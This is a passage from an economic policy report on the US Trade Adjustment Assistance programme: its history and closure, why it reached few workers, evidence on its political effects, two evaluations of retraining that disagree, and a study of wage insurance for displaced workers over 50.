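Before 1962, the usual remedy for an industry harmed by a tariff cut was to restore the tariff. Presidents were reluctant to do this. Between 1947 and 1962 they acted in only 15 of the 41 cases in which the Tariff Commission, the federal body that investigated such complaints, had found harm or split evenly. President Kennedy wanted large tariff cuts in a deal with Europe and proposed TAA as a better way to help those the cuts harmed. *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (Richardson 1980) describes how little the program did at first.

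Under the 1962 law, workers had to prove that a US trade concession had increased imports and that the increase was the major cause of their layoff. The Tariff Commission took "major" to mean the single most important cause. Factories also lose business to recessions, new technology and American rivals, so hardly anyone could prove that imports mattered most. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reports 26 applications and no approvals over at least the first six years. Richardson counts only six refusals. The two counts may cover different things, but both sources agree that nobody got help until late 1969.

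The commission then relaxed its interpretation. In 1973, President Nixon proposed phasing out TAA and paying more generous benefits to all unemployed workers, a plan under which officials would no longer have had to decide why a worker had lost a job. But Congress kept TAA and loosened the test in the Trade Act of 1974. Imports had only to contribute importantly to the layoff, and it no longer mattered whether a trade concession had caused the imports. The Labor Department took over the decisions and had 60 days to make each one.

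By Richardson's figures, the government certified about 54,000 workers in the twelve and a half years under the old law and nearly 132,000 in 1976 alone. It certified 1.3 million from 1975 to 1981, almost 700,000 of them in 1980, when a recession hit the car industry.

The looser test also admitted many people who had not lost their jobs for good. Richardson compared 963 workers who first received TAA payments in 1976 with 538 who received only UI. In the TAA group, 25 per cent had been permanently laid off, compared with 57 per cent of the UI group. A further 58 per cent of TAA recipients were on temporary layoff, and 17 per cent were working reduced hours. About three in five went back to their old firm. One certification covered every layoff at the firm for two years, so a car plant could lay workers off and recall them more than once while the government topped up their income.

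President Reagan proposed ending TAA, and in 1981 Congress cut the allowances. The Labor Department also became stricter, approving fewer than 15 per cent of applications in 1981 and 1982, down from 81 per cent in 1980. Applications fell sharply, and one expert thought many workers believed the government had abolished the programme.

Congress widened eligibility again each time it needed votes for trade legislation. A programme linked to the 1993 North American trade agreement added workers whose plants moved to Mexico or Canada. The 2002 trade law added workers who made components for products facing import competition, and introduced the health credit. In 2009, during the Great Recession, Congress admitted service workers for the first time. The Labor Department certified about 280,000 workers in fiscal year 2010, the most since 1980, partly because of the recession.

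### Closed since 2022

The 2015 law that renewed TAA also set the terms for ending it. From July 2021, service workers could no longer qualify, and workers whose jobs had moved abroad generally qualified only if the destination had a free trade agreement with the United States, which China does not have. The Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025) estimates that the service-worker change excluded more than 40,000 workers, including some who would have qualified through trade commission rulings, and that the offshoring change excluded about 23,000.

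TAA closed to new groups at the end of June 2022. The House of Representatives had passed two bills that would have extended it, but neither extension became law. The Department of Labor (2022) announced that it would immediately stop ruling on petitions. People in certified groups who had not yet been laid off also lost their eligibility, including about 1,925 employees of the appliance maker Electrolux in Tennessee.

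Petitions kept arriving, and by March 2025 the Department of Labor had 1,147 that it could not investigate, covering 192,296 workers by the petitioners' own estimates. Nobody has checked whether trade caused these layoffs. The petitions include 5,000 workers at the pharmacy chain CVS Health in Indiana and 956 at Google in California, so some might well have failed. In May 2025 the department shut down its online filing system.

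In late 2026 the programme still serves people who qualified before its closure. For example, workers who lost their jobs when a U.S. Steel plant closed in 2016 can still claim training, because that right never expires. The Department of Labor requests $28.8 million in its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, compared with the $790 million Congress provided in 2017. Most of the money would keep state offices ready for people who might still make claims, because states must run TAA to keep a federal tax credit linked to unemployment insurance.

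The House of Representatives' *TAA Modernization Act* (2026) would revive the programme and let a single worker file a petition. The bill has made no progress since Representative Linda Sánchez introduced it on 4 March, according to Congress.wiki's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026). The administration wants to serve trade-affected workers through the general employment system instead.

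### How many it reached

TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Equitable Growth compares these figures with as many as 2 million jobs lost to Chinese imports in the early to mid-2000s. On that comparison, over the three years the programme covered about one worker for every five jobs lost, and fewer than one entered training for every thirteen.

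That probably overstates the shortfall, because the job losses did not all fall in those three years. The industry study's 2.0 million losses were spread over 1999 to 2011, or about 167,000 a year. Many of those were openings that never appeared for young people, which TAA was not meant to replace. But the 130,000 covered workers include people hurt by imports from any country and by offshoring, and "covered" means only that they could claim. The figures therefore do not give a reliable coverage rate. Training is a clearer weakness, since even at 167,000 lost jobs a year, the programme trained fewer than three people for every ten jobs lost.

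### Why so few people got help

The causation test excluded many people whom trade had harmed indirectly. Staff at a café that lost its customers when a furniture plant closed would normally not have qualified, because the café neither competed with imports nor supplied the plant. Service workers generally had no access to the program before 2009.

Similar groups of workers could also get different decisions, because some investigators were much more likely than others to approve petitions from the same industry. Such a test would be harder to apply to AI, because investigators would have no equivalent of import figures.

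Someone also had to file a petition for each group of workers. Unions filed many of these petitions and helped members claim the benefits, so workers at small non-union workshops were at a disadvantage. State agencies could have found more of these workers, but in the 1980s the agencies had to apply for administrative funding every year and could not hire permanent staff for this work.

Even successful petitioners in Richardson's sample received their first payment an average of 14 months after losing their jobs. About half of that time passed before anyone applied, so the 60-day limit on decisions addressed only part of the delay. Almost four in five recipients got a lump sum, which made up for some lost pay but came too late to support them while they retrained. Richardson calculates that the delays made first-year income losses more than 50 per cent larger than with prompt payments. Waiting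 times shortened in 1979 and 1980, but Equitable Growth reports that later recipients also often waited months or years for services.

Many recipients did not want training. Between 1975 and 1979, only one in 30 entered it, which is unsurprising if most expected their old jobs back. Congress later tied the program's cash allowance more closely to training, but some workers could not find a good course or didn't think one was worth the lost wages. Workers also had to decide about training soon after losing their jobs, when some were still in shock.

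Equitable Growth argues that officials tried too hard to keep out workers the program wasn't meant for, and recommends accepting some errors of that kind to reach more of the workers it was meant for. The record of the 1960s supports this. But officials also had reason to worry, because in the 1970s the looser test sent much of the money to workers who soon returned to their old employers. Requiring layoffs to be permanent would have addressed that problem more directly than a stricter test of whether trade caused them.

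### Where the money went instead

Comparing government payments across places affected by import competition avoids the difficulty of counting lost jobs. Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared commuting zones at the 75th and 25th percentiles of growth in exposure to Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007. According to IZA World of Labor, TAA spending per resident rose only $0.23 more in the harder-hit zone. The difference for medical benefits, federal income assistance, and Social Security retirement and disability benefits was more than $45, nearly 200 times as large.

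Total transfer payments rose by about $6 per resident for every extra $100 of import exposure per worker. At that rate, the furniture town with $2,000 of exposure would receive about $108 more per resident than the town with $200. Taxpayers were therefore already paying a good deal towards the costs of the China shock, but little of the money helped people return to work. People who go on disability benefits usually leave the labour force for good, and the rise in retirement benefits suggests that some workers retired early.

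The gap in spending exaggerates the gap in the number of people each programme helped. TAA payments stopped after two and a half years at most, while a disability or retirement pension can continue for decades. Medical care is also expensive, and poorer families may have qualified for it even if no one in them had lost a factory job. But these differences are unlikely to account for a ratio of almost 200 to one. In his IZA article, David Autor calls trade adjustment programmes "too small to be economically consequential".

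Help for whole towns was even more limited. After the North American Free Trade Agreement, Congress set up a fund of loans and grants for affected counties, but it took more than three years to start paying out and received less than $45 million in total. A larger programme for communities, created in 2009, had ended by 2012.

### Did compensation reduce the backlash against trade?

TAA was also meant to reduce opposition to free trade among the workers it hurt. Richardson cites an early survey in which 34 per cent of Americans said they would basically oppose free trade, but only 15 per cent said they would still oppose it if the workers who lost their jobs suffered no financial loss and retrained for jobs at least as good. TAA never offered anything close to that. By the 1970s, unions were calling it "burial insurance", and the main union federation, the AFL-CIO, opposed it for a time.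 Equitable Growth summarises three later studies of whether the help TAA did provide had political effects.

In a study of the 2004 presidential election, Yotam Margalit used TAA applications to measure how many jobs each area had lost to foreign competition. These losses turned voters against the incumbent Republicans more than other job losses did. The reaction was larger where a greater share of workers had applied for TAA and been refused. Margalit found that officials had not refused more applications in Democratic-leaning counties, a bias that would have produced the same pattern.

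Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc used 25 years of data to test whether TAA reduced demands for protection. Requests for tariff relief were less likely to come from counties with more successful TAA petitions in the past. Refused petitions showed no such pattern. This fits the idea that compensation makes workers less hostile to imports. Another possible explanation is that petitions were more likely to be approved where imports had already closed a factory for good, so its owners had no reason to request a tariff.

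Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that Donald Trump, who campaigned against existing trade deals in 2016, won a smaller share of the vote in counties where the Labor Department had approved more TAA petitions. This was true in both the Republican primary and the general election, and the differences were statistically significant but modest.

All three studies rely on TAA petitions, which people filed more readily in some places than in others. A county with active unions would probably have had more petitions and better-prepared ones, and its residents might have voted differently even without TAA. The agreement between the studies makes a political effect plausible, but its size is uncertain.

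## Did Trade Adjustment Assistance raise earnings? Two evaluations that disagree

TAA's main purpose was to get displaced workers back into decent jobs. Its success is hard to test because qualified workers had a legal right to help, which ruled out randomly denying it to some of them. Two large studies used other comparison groups and reached opposite conclusions. An evaluation for the Labor Department found that participants still earned less than similar workers four years after losing their jobs. A study of Census Bureau records found that workers whose petitions succeeded earned about $50,000 more over ten years than workers whose petitions failed.

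### Matching participants to similar claimants

The research firms Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates evaluated TAA for the Labor Department. In *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012) compared TAA participants with people who had also lost manufacturing jobs in 2005 and 2006 and claimed UI in the same areas, but who did not qualify for TAA. They used propensity score matching, in which a statistical model estimates how likely each person is to be a participant, based here on age, education, health, family, occupation, union membership, years in the job, previous pay and other recorded characteristics. They then compared participants with non-participants who had similar scores.

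*The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) summarises the whole project. The 25 states that supplied full data had almost 90 per cent of the country's eligible workers. The evaluators counted as participants only the people who received a substantial benefit, such as training, a weekly allowance or the health credit, which was about half of those eligible. Interviewers telephoned both groups about 29 months after the UI claim and again nearly two years later.

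Participants received more training than the comparison group. They spent an average of 49 weeks in education or training, against 6 weeks, and 51 per cent gained a credential, against 21 per cent. But they earned less in every year. Muhlhausen (2013), in *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, a Heritage Foundation paper that urged Congress to let the programme expire, lists the shortfalls in years one to four as $12,674, $12,987, $7,451 and $3,273. The large early gaps are unsurprising, since people in full-time courses earn little. In the fourth year, however, participants worked about as many weeks as the comparison group (33 against 35) and still earned less, because their new jobs paid worse. Their most recent jobs paid an average of $11.81 an hour, against $12.59 for the comparison group.

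Participants collected $2,933 more in unemployment insurance over the four years, plus the TAA allowance, but their total income was still lower. They were also less likely to have health insurance, despite the tax credit, because fewer of them had jobs that provided coverage.

The estimated effect depends on the comparison group. The TAA allowance began only when UI ran out, so people who found work within six months had little reason to enter the programme. Among participants, 82.6 per cent used up their UI, compared with 45.3 per cent of the matched claimants. The comparison group therefore included many people who had found jobs quickly, perhaps because they were easier to employ in ways the records did not capture. When Schochet and his co-authors compared participants only with claimants who had used up their UI, participants worked about three weeks more in the fourth year and earned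 about the same.

This second comparison probably overstates TAA's effect. Some participants could have found work sooner but stayed out of work because the programme paid them to train, and the analysis compares them with people who had looked for six months without success. The evaluators treat the two results as lower and upper bounds on the true effect, and even the upper bound shows no gain in fourth-year earnings.

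Three older studies that also compared participants with similar workers found little gain in pay. Muhlhausen presents them as a consensus that TAA did not work, but two found that people who trained were more likely to be in work afterwards. In one, 83.9 per cent of TAA trainees were re-employed, compared with 73.7 per cent of the comparison group, although TAA participants in that study took a 10 per cent pay cut.

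### What makes up the $53,802

The evaluators also estimated whether the programme was worth its cost and found a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. They valued everything in 2006 terms, using a discount rate of 4 per cent a year. The total is the sum of a loss to participants and a loss to everyone else:

| Item | Participants | Everyone else | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower pay and fringe benefits | loss | – | loss |
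| Lower taxes on that pay | gain | loss | cancels out |
| UI, TAA allowances and other cash support | gain | loss | cancels out |
| Training, job-search services and administration | – | loss | loss |
| Net result | −$26,837 | −$26,965 | −$53,802 |

Cash support cancels out because participants gain each dollar of allowance that taxpayers lose. The remaining loss is the output that participants did not produce and the cost of the services they used. The programme's own costs, about $13,500, make up just over half of the loss to everyone else.

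Lost earnings are the largest item, totalling $36,385 over four years (Muhlhausen gives $37,133), or about two-thirds of the social loss before counting fringe benefits. The U.S. Department of Labor's *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (2013) also attributes the lost earnings to participants being out of work for a long time and then returning to lower hourly wages. On average they spent almost 80 weeks in the programme.

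The calculation stops after four years, so it counts the full cost of training but few of its possible benefits. D'Amico and Schochet therefore worked out that participants would have to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the matched claimants, from the fifth year until retirement, to recover their own loss. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, that would take about 23 years. If the comparison group is people who exhausted their UI, $757 a year would be enough, but neither amount would cover the loss to the rest of society.

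The evaluators add that TAA's benefits would exceed its costs if it helped even modestly to pass free-trade laws. That is possible, since the gains from trade are large and spread over the whole population. But this argument assumes that TAA won votes in Congress, and it cannot justify the training, because cash payments alone might have won the same votes.

### Lenient and strict investigators

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained*, used the TAA approval process to find a comparison group. Because some investigators were more lenient than others, workers who lost similar jobs could have quite different chances of getting TAA, depending on who handled their petition.

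Hyman measured each investigator's leniency as the share of petitions that person approved over their career, leaving out the petition in question so that its outcome would not help predict itself. He then used leniency as an instrument. The first stage estimates how much leniency raises the chance of approval. The second relates workers' later earnings to the chance of approval predicted from leniency, as the China shock study did with predicted imports.

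In the first stage, a 10-percentage-point rise in an investigator's leniency raised the chance of approval by about 6 points. Suppose investigator A approves 70 per cent of cases and investigator B 50 per cent. Workers assigned to A are then about 12 points more likely to be approved. If approval raises annual earnings by $10,000, average earnings will be about $1,200 higher among all of A's workers, approved or not, than among B's. Researchers observe the $1,200 and the 12 points, and divide $1,200 by 0.12 to get the $10,000.

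The method works only if lenient and strict investigators receive similar cases. The Labor Department told Hyman that it assigned petitions mainly by workload, but also by investigators' experience with a company or industry. An investigator who specialised in textiles might approve many petitions because textile workers really had lost their jobs to imports. Hyman therefore compared workers only within narrowly defined industries and controlled for how many of an industry's cases each investigator had handled.

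With these controls, workers' age, schooling, previous pay and other characteristics did not jointly predict which kind of investigator they got, though they did predict approval. The estimated effect of approval on earnings before the layoffs was $334 a year, with a standard error of $660, so it was indistinguishable from zero. Assignment looks close to random only after these adjustments, since without the industry controls, workers' characteristics in the three years before the decision were not balanced across investigators.

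The method also assumes that investigators affect earnings only through their decisions, which is plausible because they worked in Washington and most workers would never have met them. It further assumes that a strict investigator never approves a petition that a lenient one would refuse. Nobody can check this case by case, but Hyman found that more lenient investigators were more likely to approve petitions in every subgroup he examined.

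A direct comparison gives a very different result. Approved workers earned $964 a year less after the training period than workers in the same industries whose petitions failed. This does not show that TAA did harm, because TAA was designed to approve workers whose industries were losing to imports.

### A gain of $50,000 that faded

Hyman linked petitions filed between 1990 and 2011 with quarterly earnings records in 24 states and the District of Columbia. His main sample has 177,000 workers who had earned at least a full-time minimum wage for two years and no more than $50,000 in any year before the petition. The table gives the estimated effect of approval on annual earnings, in 2010 dollars.

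| Years after the decision | Effect on annual earnings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$8,117 | $4,376 |
| 1 | −$2,658 | $4,298 |
| 2 | +$6,350 | $4,790 |
| 3 | +$9,259 | $5,885 |
| 4 | +$8,715 | $4,781 |
| 5 | +$7,187 | $3,692 |
| 6 | +$8,375 | $3,790 |
| 7 | +$7,948 | $3,871 |
| 8 | +$4,845 | $2,808 |
| 9 | +$5,013 | $2,735 |
| 10 | +$979 | $1,421 |

Approved workers earned about $10,800 less in the first two years, while many of them were training, and about $58,700 more over the next nine. Hyman rounds the net gain of $47,900 to $50,000. By the tenth year the annual gain had shrunk to almost nothing. A 2022 Census Bureau working paper, also titled *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained*, reports the same $50,000 gain and decline over time. The figures for forgone earnings and the rate of return come from the 2018 draft.

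The yearly estimates are imprecise, and only those for years 6 and 7 differ from zero at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Hyman also reports an average effect for years 2 to 10 of $10,256 a year. Its confidence interval runs from about $300 to $20,200, so the data are consistent with anything from a trivial gain to a very large one. This average is also hard to reconcile with the table, where the nine yearly effects average about $6,500, and Hyman does not explain the difference.

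The data end in 2011, so the tenth-year estimate uses only petitions decided by 2001, while the estimates for earlier years also include later petitions. Part of the fading could therefore come from a change in which workers the data cover. Hyman tested whether workers dropping out of the records explained the fading and found that it did not.

Most of the gain came from working more. Approved workers were employed for 0.64 more quarters a year, or about eight weeks. Hyman values this extra work at $33,800 over nine years, two-thirds of the total gain of $50,000, and attributes the remaining third to better pay. But the $50,000 also subtracts the losses during training. Extra work accounts for 58 per cent of the $58,700 gained over the nine years alone, so better pay may have mattered somewhat more than he suggests.

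Hyman then calculated an internal rate of return, the interest rate at which the later gains would exactly repay the initial costs. For workers, whose only cost was forgone earnings, the return was 49.5 per cent. The return to society depends on how much taxes harm the economy. It is 9.1 per cent if raising a dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 25 cents, 4.0 per cent if the extra cost is 50 cents, and zero if it is 75 cents, which gives his range of 0 to 9.1 per cent. He regards the range as a lower bound, partly because TAA may have kept some people off disability benefits.

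### Why the answers differ

The two studies disagree within the first four years, so the difference in follow-up, four years in one and ten in the other, does not by itself explain the disagreement. Three years after the decision, Hyman's approved workers were earning $9,259 more than they would have without approval, whereas participants in the 2012 evaluation were $3,273 behind in their fourth year. On Hyman's estimates, approved workers had recovered all of their forgone earnings by then. The evaluators hoped that gains would appear after their study ended and last until retirement, but Hyman's later data give this little support, because the gains had almost gone after ten years.

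The two studies agree about the early losses, once both are measured per eligible worker, but disagree about what happened after people finished training. Hyman's are intent-to-treat estimates, which cover everyone whose petition succeeded, including people who never claimed a benefit. Schochet and colleagues measured the effect on participants only, but they also found that eligible workers who did not take part earned about the same as their own matched group for two years. Since about half of those eligible took part, the participants' loss of $25,700 over the first two years comes to roughly $12,800 per eligible worker, close to Hyman's figure of $10,800.

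The Great Recession probably explains some of the disagreement. About half of the trainees in the 2012 evaluation finished their courses after the recession began, while most of the comparison group had gone back to work earlier. Muhlhausen replies, quoting the evaluators, that the recession probably lowered earnings in both groups. But it may not have lowered them equally, because someone two years into a new job in 2008 had a better chance of keeping it than a newly trained worker had of finding one. Hyman's petitions span two decades, so his results depend much less on one bad year for job-hunting.

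The rules also changed in 2002, when Congress doubled the extra weeks of allowance for people in training from 26 to 52. The 2012 evaluation covers only workers under the more generous rules, which made it easier to stay out of work longer. Many of Hyman's workers lost their jobs before the change.

Selection bias is the most serious doubt about the 2012 evaluation. If workers with poor prospects were more likely to take part, and matching on recorded traits did not fully account for this, the evaluation would make TAA look worse than it was. The results for eligible workers who did not take part offer a partial check. If participants had worse prospects than other eligible workers, the non-participants should have earned more than their matched comparison group. They earned about the same, which suggests that the bias was modest. However, trade-hit workers may have had worse prospects overall,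 and this could have hidden the bias.

Hyman's method largely avoids this problem because workers did not choose their investigator. But it measures the effect only for petitions that a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would refuse. Almost any investigator would have approved TAA for workers at a steel mill that closed because of Chinese imports, so such cases contribute little to the estimate. In the doubtful cases, automation or weak demand may have been as much to blame as trade. These workers might have had better prospects after retraining because their industries were not collapsing. Hyman found no significant differences between industries more and less open to trade.

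A bigger difficulty with Hyman's result is its size. If only half of approved workers took part, and only they gained, the effect per participant was twice the effect per approved worker. In year 4 that would be about $17,400 a year, or 65 per cent of what these workers had earned before the layoffs ($26,880). Hyman cites take-up rates of 25 to 45 per cent, which would make the effect larger still. TAA could have raised average earnings that much only if most participants would otherwise have been out of work for years. Hyman takes incomplete take-up to mean that his estimates understate the benefit of participating, but it could equally mean that his central estimates are too high. His confidence intervals are wide enough to allow a true effect half as large, which would be much easier to believe.

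Differences in accounting matter less than they seem to. Both studies count training and forgone earnings as costs and treat income support as mostly a transfer. Hyman is stricter because he also counts the economic damage from taxes and from people searching less hard for work while they receive benefits, which the evaluators leave out. If raising a dollar in taxes does 25 cents of damage, each dollar of income support has a social cost of about 60 cents. Hyman still gets the better result because he finds much higher earnings after training.

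If the participants in the 2012 evaluation had gone on to make Hyman's gains for years 5 to 10, they would have gained roughly $25,000 each in 2006 dollars, discounted at 4 per cent. That would nearly cover the participants' own loss but leave society with a net loss of more than $28,000 per participant. If only half of approved workers took part, the gains per participant would be twice as large, and society would come close to breaking even. On these figures, a positive return needs either the larger version of Hyman's effect or better early results than the workers of 2005 and 2006 had.

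### Longer courses and weaker local economies

Hyman interprets the fading as a sign that short courses teach skills that soon go out of date. To support this, he compares states where TAA participants typically had shorter training with states where they had longer training. In the short-training states, the gain peaked at $12,371 in year 3 and fell to $4,279 by year 9. In the long-training states, it peaked at $9,627 in year 6 and was still $5,777 in year 9.

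Over the full period from year 0 to year 9, however, approved workers gained less in total in long-training states (about $43,300) than in short-training states (about $58,600). Workers in longer courses lost more pay at the start, and the total gain in long-training states had not caught up after ten years. In year 9 the yearly gain there was only about $1,500 larger, and at that rate catching up would take another ten years. States that fund longer courses may also differ in other ways that affect earnings, and most of the yearly estimates are imprecise. D'Amico and Schochet found that the length of training did not seem to matter, although they stress that their comparison does not establish cause. People who started training sooner did do better.

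The occupation people trained for may matter more. Only 37 per cent of those who took occupational courses and had a job in the fourth year were working in the field they had trained for. The share was more than half among those who trained as health practitioners, in production or in transport, and about a third among those who trained for office and administrative support. Hyman's list of the jobs that TAA participants most often trained for between 2001 and 2007 includes computer operators, office clerks and transcribing-machine operators, as well as medical assistants and nursing aides. Office clerks now have fairly high AI exposure scores, so a retraining programme that followed the same pattern today could send people into work that AI is also changing.

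Hyman found no effect on formal education, while the 2012 evaluation found a 30-point rise in credentials, but the two measured different things. Hyman's records show only whether someone finished high school or attended college, not whether they gained a vocational certificate, and education is estimated rather than reported for about five in six workers. His result therefore cannot rule out that many people gained useful qualifications.

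TAA seems to have helped most where jobs were scarce. Hyman divided counties by whether unemployment was above or below the median when workers lost their jobs. Approval was worth almost twice as much in the high-unemployment counties. Nine years later, approved workers from those counties were also about 20 percentage points more likely to be working in a different commuting zone and 28 points more likely to have changed industry. The gains were concentrated among people who moved, though movers may be more ambitious or adaptable to begin with. Approval had no clear effect on moving in the low-unemployment counties.

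This result is consistent with the recession explanation. A person who loses a job in a depressed town passes up few good jobs by training, and can look for work elsewhere afterwards. The trainees of 2005 and 2006, by contrast, passed up jobs in a fairly strong economy and finished training in a weak one. Hyman's large effects on moving are harder to reconcile with the 2012 evaluation, which found that TAA had very small effects on mobility. There were fewer places worth moving to during the recession, which may explain part of the difference. Hyman's records also cover only some states, so a worker who moved to one of the others appears in them as having no job.

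### Workers whom neither study covers

Workers at plants where nobody filed a petition are missing from the treated group in both studies, and from the comparison group in Hyman's. They often worked at small non-union workplaces, and their prospects may have differed from those of the workers who did apply. Hyman also had to match petitions to Census records by name and address, and he kept only clear matches, which cover about 13 per cent of the plants with petitions. He describes the matched plants as representative of rural, stand-alone manufacturing plants. His sample does not include Michigan, Ohio and Wisconsin, which have many car and machinery plants.

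The two studies provide almost no evidence about service or office workers. The 2012 evaluation covers manufacturing workers who lost their jobs before service workers could qualify for assistance. Hyman left out anyone who had earned more than $50,000 in a year before the petition, about the top 15 per cent, because he thought they were unlikely to retrain. That cutoff would often exclude laid-off accountants and programmers.

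The studies also do little to explain why so many eligible people did not take part. Hyman calls this a puzzle, since a return of 49.5 per cent should have attracted almost everyone. Lack of information, lack of money and the usual doubts about training may each explain part of it. If Hyman's estimate of the average gain is too high, the doubters may have been right to stay out. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and an estimate of the average effect of approval does not help to choose between them.

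A programme can also harm people outside it. If a retrained machinist gets a hospital job that another applicant would otherwise have got, both studies would count the machinist's gain but not the applicant's loss. Hyman argues that this was probably not the main effect, because approved workers tended to move into other regions and industries instead of getting ahead of other local applicants. But they would still compete with applicants in those regions and industries, and he acknowledges that he did not test directly for harm to other workers.

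## Wage insurance for displaced workers over 50

Displaced workers who retrain give up pay now in return for a better job later, but those close to retirement have little time to benefit. TAA therefore offered older workers an alternative called wage insurance. Workers who took a lower-paid job could skip the training and receive half the difference between their old and new pay for a limited time.

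### Half the gap, within limits

To qualify, workers had to be at least 50 when they started the new job and belong to a certified group. They also had to work for a different firm from the one that had laid them off, which excluded workers on temporary layoff, who had received much of TAA's money in the 1970s. Payments could last up to two years and total no more than $10,000. Workers earning more than $50,000 a year in the new job were ineligible.

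If a machine operator's pay falls from $50,000 to $36,000, wage insurance pays half the $14,000 gap, or $7,000 a year, which brings first-year income to $43,000. The operator reaches the $10,000 cap after about 17 months and so receives only $3,000 in the second year. Over the two years, the payments replace 36 per cent of the lost pay. The cap reduces payments to anyone who collects for two years after a pay cut of more than $10,000 a year. The average recipient got about $5,600, and 85 per cent never reached the cap.

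The two years began when the worker found a job or when regular UI ran out, whichever came first. If the machine operator found the new job a year after UI ran out, only one year of payments would remain, worth $7,000.

Congress first set up wage insurance as a pilot under the 2002 trade law, although Equitable Growth describes it as a creation of the 2009 law that expanded TAA. The pilot required people to find a new job within 26 weeks and to choose between wage insurance and training, and few took part. The 2009 law made the program permanent and dropped the deadline. Until 2011, the program also had higher limits, with a $12,000 cap on payments and a $55,000 ceiling on earnings. More than 30,000 people received payments between 2009 and 2021.

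### Why a fiftieth birthday is informative

Only people who take a pay cut can collect wage insurance, so comparing recipients with everyone else would make the programme look harmful. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) instead compares workers by their age at layoff. When a certified plant closed, workers who had just turned 50 could claim wage insurance at once, while younger colleagues could claim only training and extended income support. Workers cannot choose their age, and a plant's certification covered everyone who lost a job there during the same period, so those just over and just under 50 should otherwise be alike.

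Like Hyman's study of TAA training, this one linked petitions to quarterly earnings records. Its main sample has 28,000 workers who lost their jobs by the end of 2013 and whose petitions succeeded. The economists fitted one line relating employment to age among workers under 50 and another among workers over 50, then measured the jump between the lines at 50, a method called a regression discontinuity design. A plain comparison of people in their late forties and early fifties would mix the effect of the programme with the effect of age, because older people are less likely to find work anyway.

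Someone who lost a job at 49 could still qualify by turning 50 before starting a new one, so the economists left out people who turned 50 soon after being laid off.

A harder problem is that disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To measure this, the economists looked at 48,500 workers whose petitions the Labor Department had refused. These workers faced the same disability rules but could not get wage insurance. Two years after the layoff, employment jumped by 8.8 percentage points at age 50 among approved workers and dropped by 7.7 points among refused workers:

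effect = 8.8 − (−7.7) = 16.5 percentage points

Almost half of this estimate comes from the refused workers, so it depends on whether the disability rules affected both groups equally. The economists checked this at age 55, when disability rules loosen again but wage insurance does not change. Approved workers' employment fell at 55 by about as much as refused workers' had fallen at 50. That supports the method, though 8.8 points is the more cautious estimate. Workers' earlier pay did not jump at age 50, and there was no unusual cluster of layoffs just above that age.

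### Back at work sooner

Eligibility for wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, and the effect faded to zero after four years. Equitable Growth reports the same range in per cent, which understates the effect. If half of a group would have had jobs anyway, a rise of 8 percentage points brings the share with jobs to 58 per cent, while a rise of 8 per cent brings it only to 54 per cent.

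Over four years, eligible workers earned $18,260 more than workers just too young to qualify, not counting the insurance payments. That was about 27 per cent above the younger group's $68,630. About four in five people in each group found work within four years, but eligible workers' first spell out of work was about three months shorter than the other group's 18 months.

Hyman and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the earnings gain, or $12,000, to the extra time in work. The remaining $6,300 comes from higher pay among people with jobs, mostly in the fourth year. This second part is less certain, because eligible workers earned only $338 a quarter more when they first returned to work, with a standard error of $629.

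Wage insurance could also push people into worse jobs, but the study found no sign of lower pay. With a payment of $7,000 a year, a $36,000 job is worth $43,000 to the machine operator, who may accept it instead of holding out for one that pays $40,000. But employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work for longer, so returning sooner probably offset the greater willingness to accept low offers. Eligible workers' new employers were similar in age and size to those of other workers, and the estimates rule out a fall of more than about 3 per cent in the pay typical of such firms. Eligible workers were no more likely to change industry, although supporters had hoped that wage insurance would help people move into growing industries.

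### How the programme pays for itself

The government pays wage insurance but saves on unemployment benefits and collects more tax when people return to work sooner. Hyman and his co-authors put these savings at $10,818 per eligible worker, slightly more than half of it from lower unemployment benefits. The split in the table is an approximation based on multiplying the average quarterly benefit of $5,031 by 1.26, the number of extra quarters in work over four years.

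| Item, per eligible worker | Effect on government budgets |
|---|---|
| Lower UI payments | +$6,300 |
| Tax on extra earnings | +$4,500 |
| Wage insurance payments | −$2,970 |
| Administration | −$149 |
| Net saving | about $7,700 |

The figure for wage insurance payments is the average payment of $5,600 multiplied by 53 per cent, the share of surveyed eligible workers who knew about the programme. This probably overstates the cost, because some workers who knew about it did not collect payments. The calculation also leaves out any savings on training and disability benefits.

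The UI saving may be overestimated, because workers who had exhausted UI and were not in training would have drawn no benefits anyway. But the extra tax would cover the programme's costs even without any UI saving. If the earnings gain were only $12,000, the lowest estimate the economists obtained when they varied their sample, the tax would fall just short of the costs and a small UI saving would make up the difference. The programme also paid for itself when they used only the approved workers. Hyman's earlier study of TAA training valued its benefits at $2.70 for each dollar of net government cost, a good return, but not enough for the training to pay for itself.

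### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

The effect is surprisingly large for a programme that paid so few people. About half of eligible workers used any TAA service, and at most a quarter of the 50-year-olds among them received wage insurance. This suggests that no more than one in eight eligible workers collected it, a share about as large as the estimated rise in employment. Taken literally, these figures imply that nearly everyone who received a payment would otherwise have been out of work.

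This is less implausible for two reasons. The main sample covers only the half of petitions where a statistical model predicted high take-up, so more than one in eight workers in it probably collected wage insurance. The insurance can also make people search harder even if they end up in a job that pays too well to qualify. But the study's model of job search, which assumes that 53 per cent of workers know about the programme, predicts that it shortens spells out of work by only about half a quarter. The estimate from the data is a full quarter, with a confidence interval from roughly 0.25 to 1.75 quarters, so the true effect could well be nearer the model's prediction.

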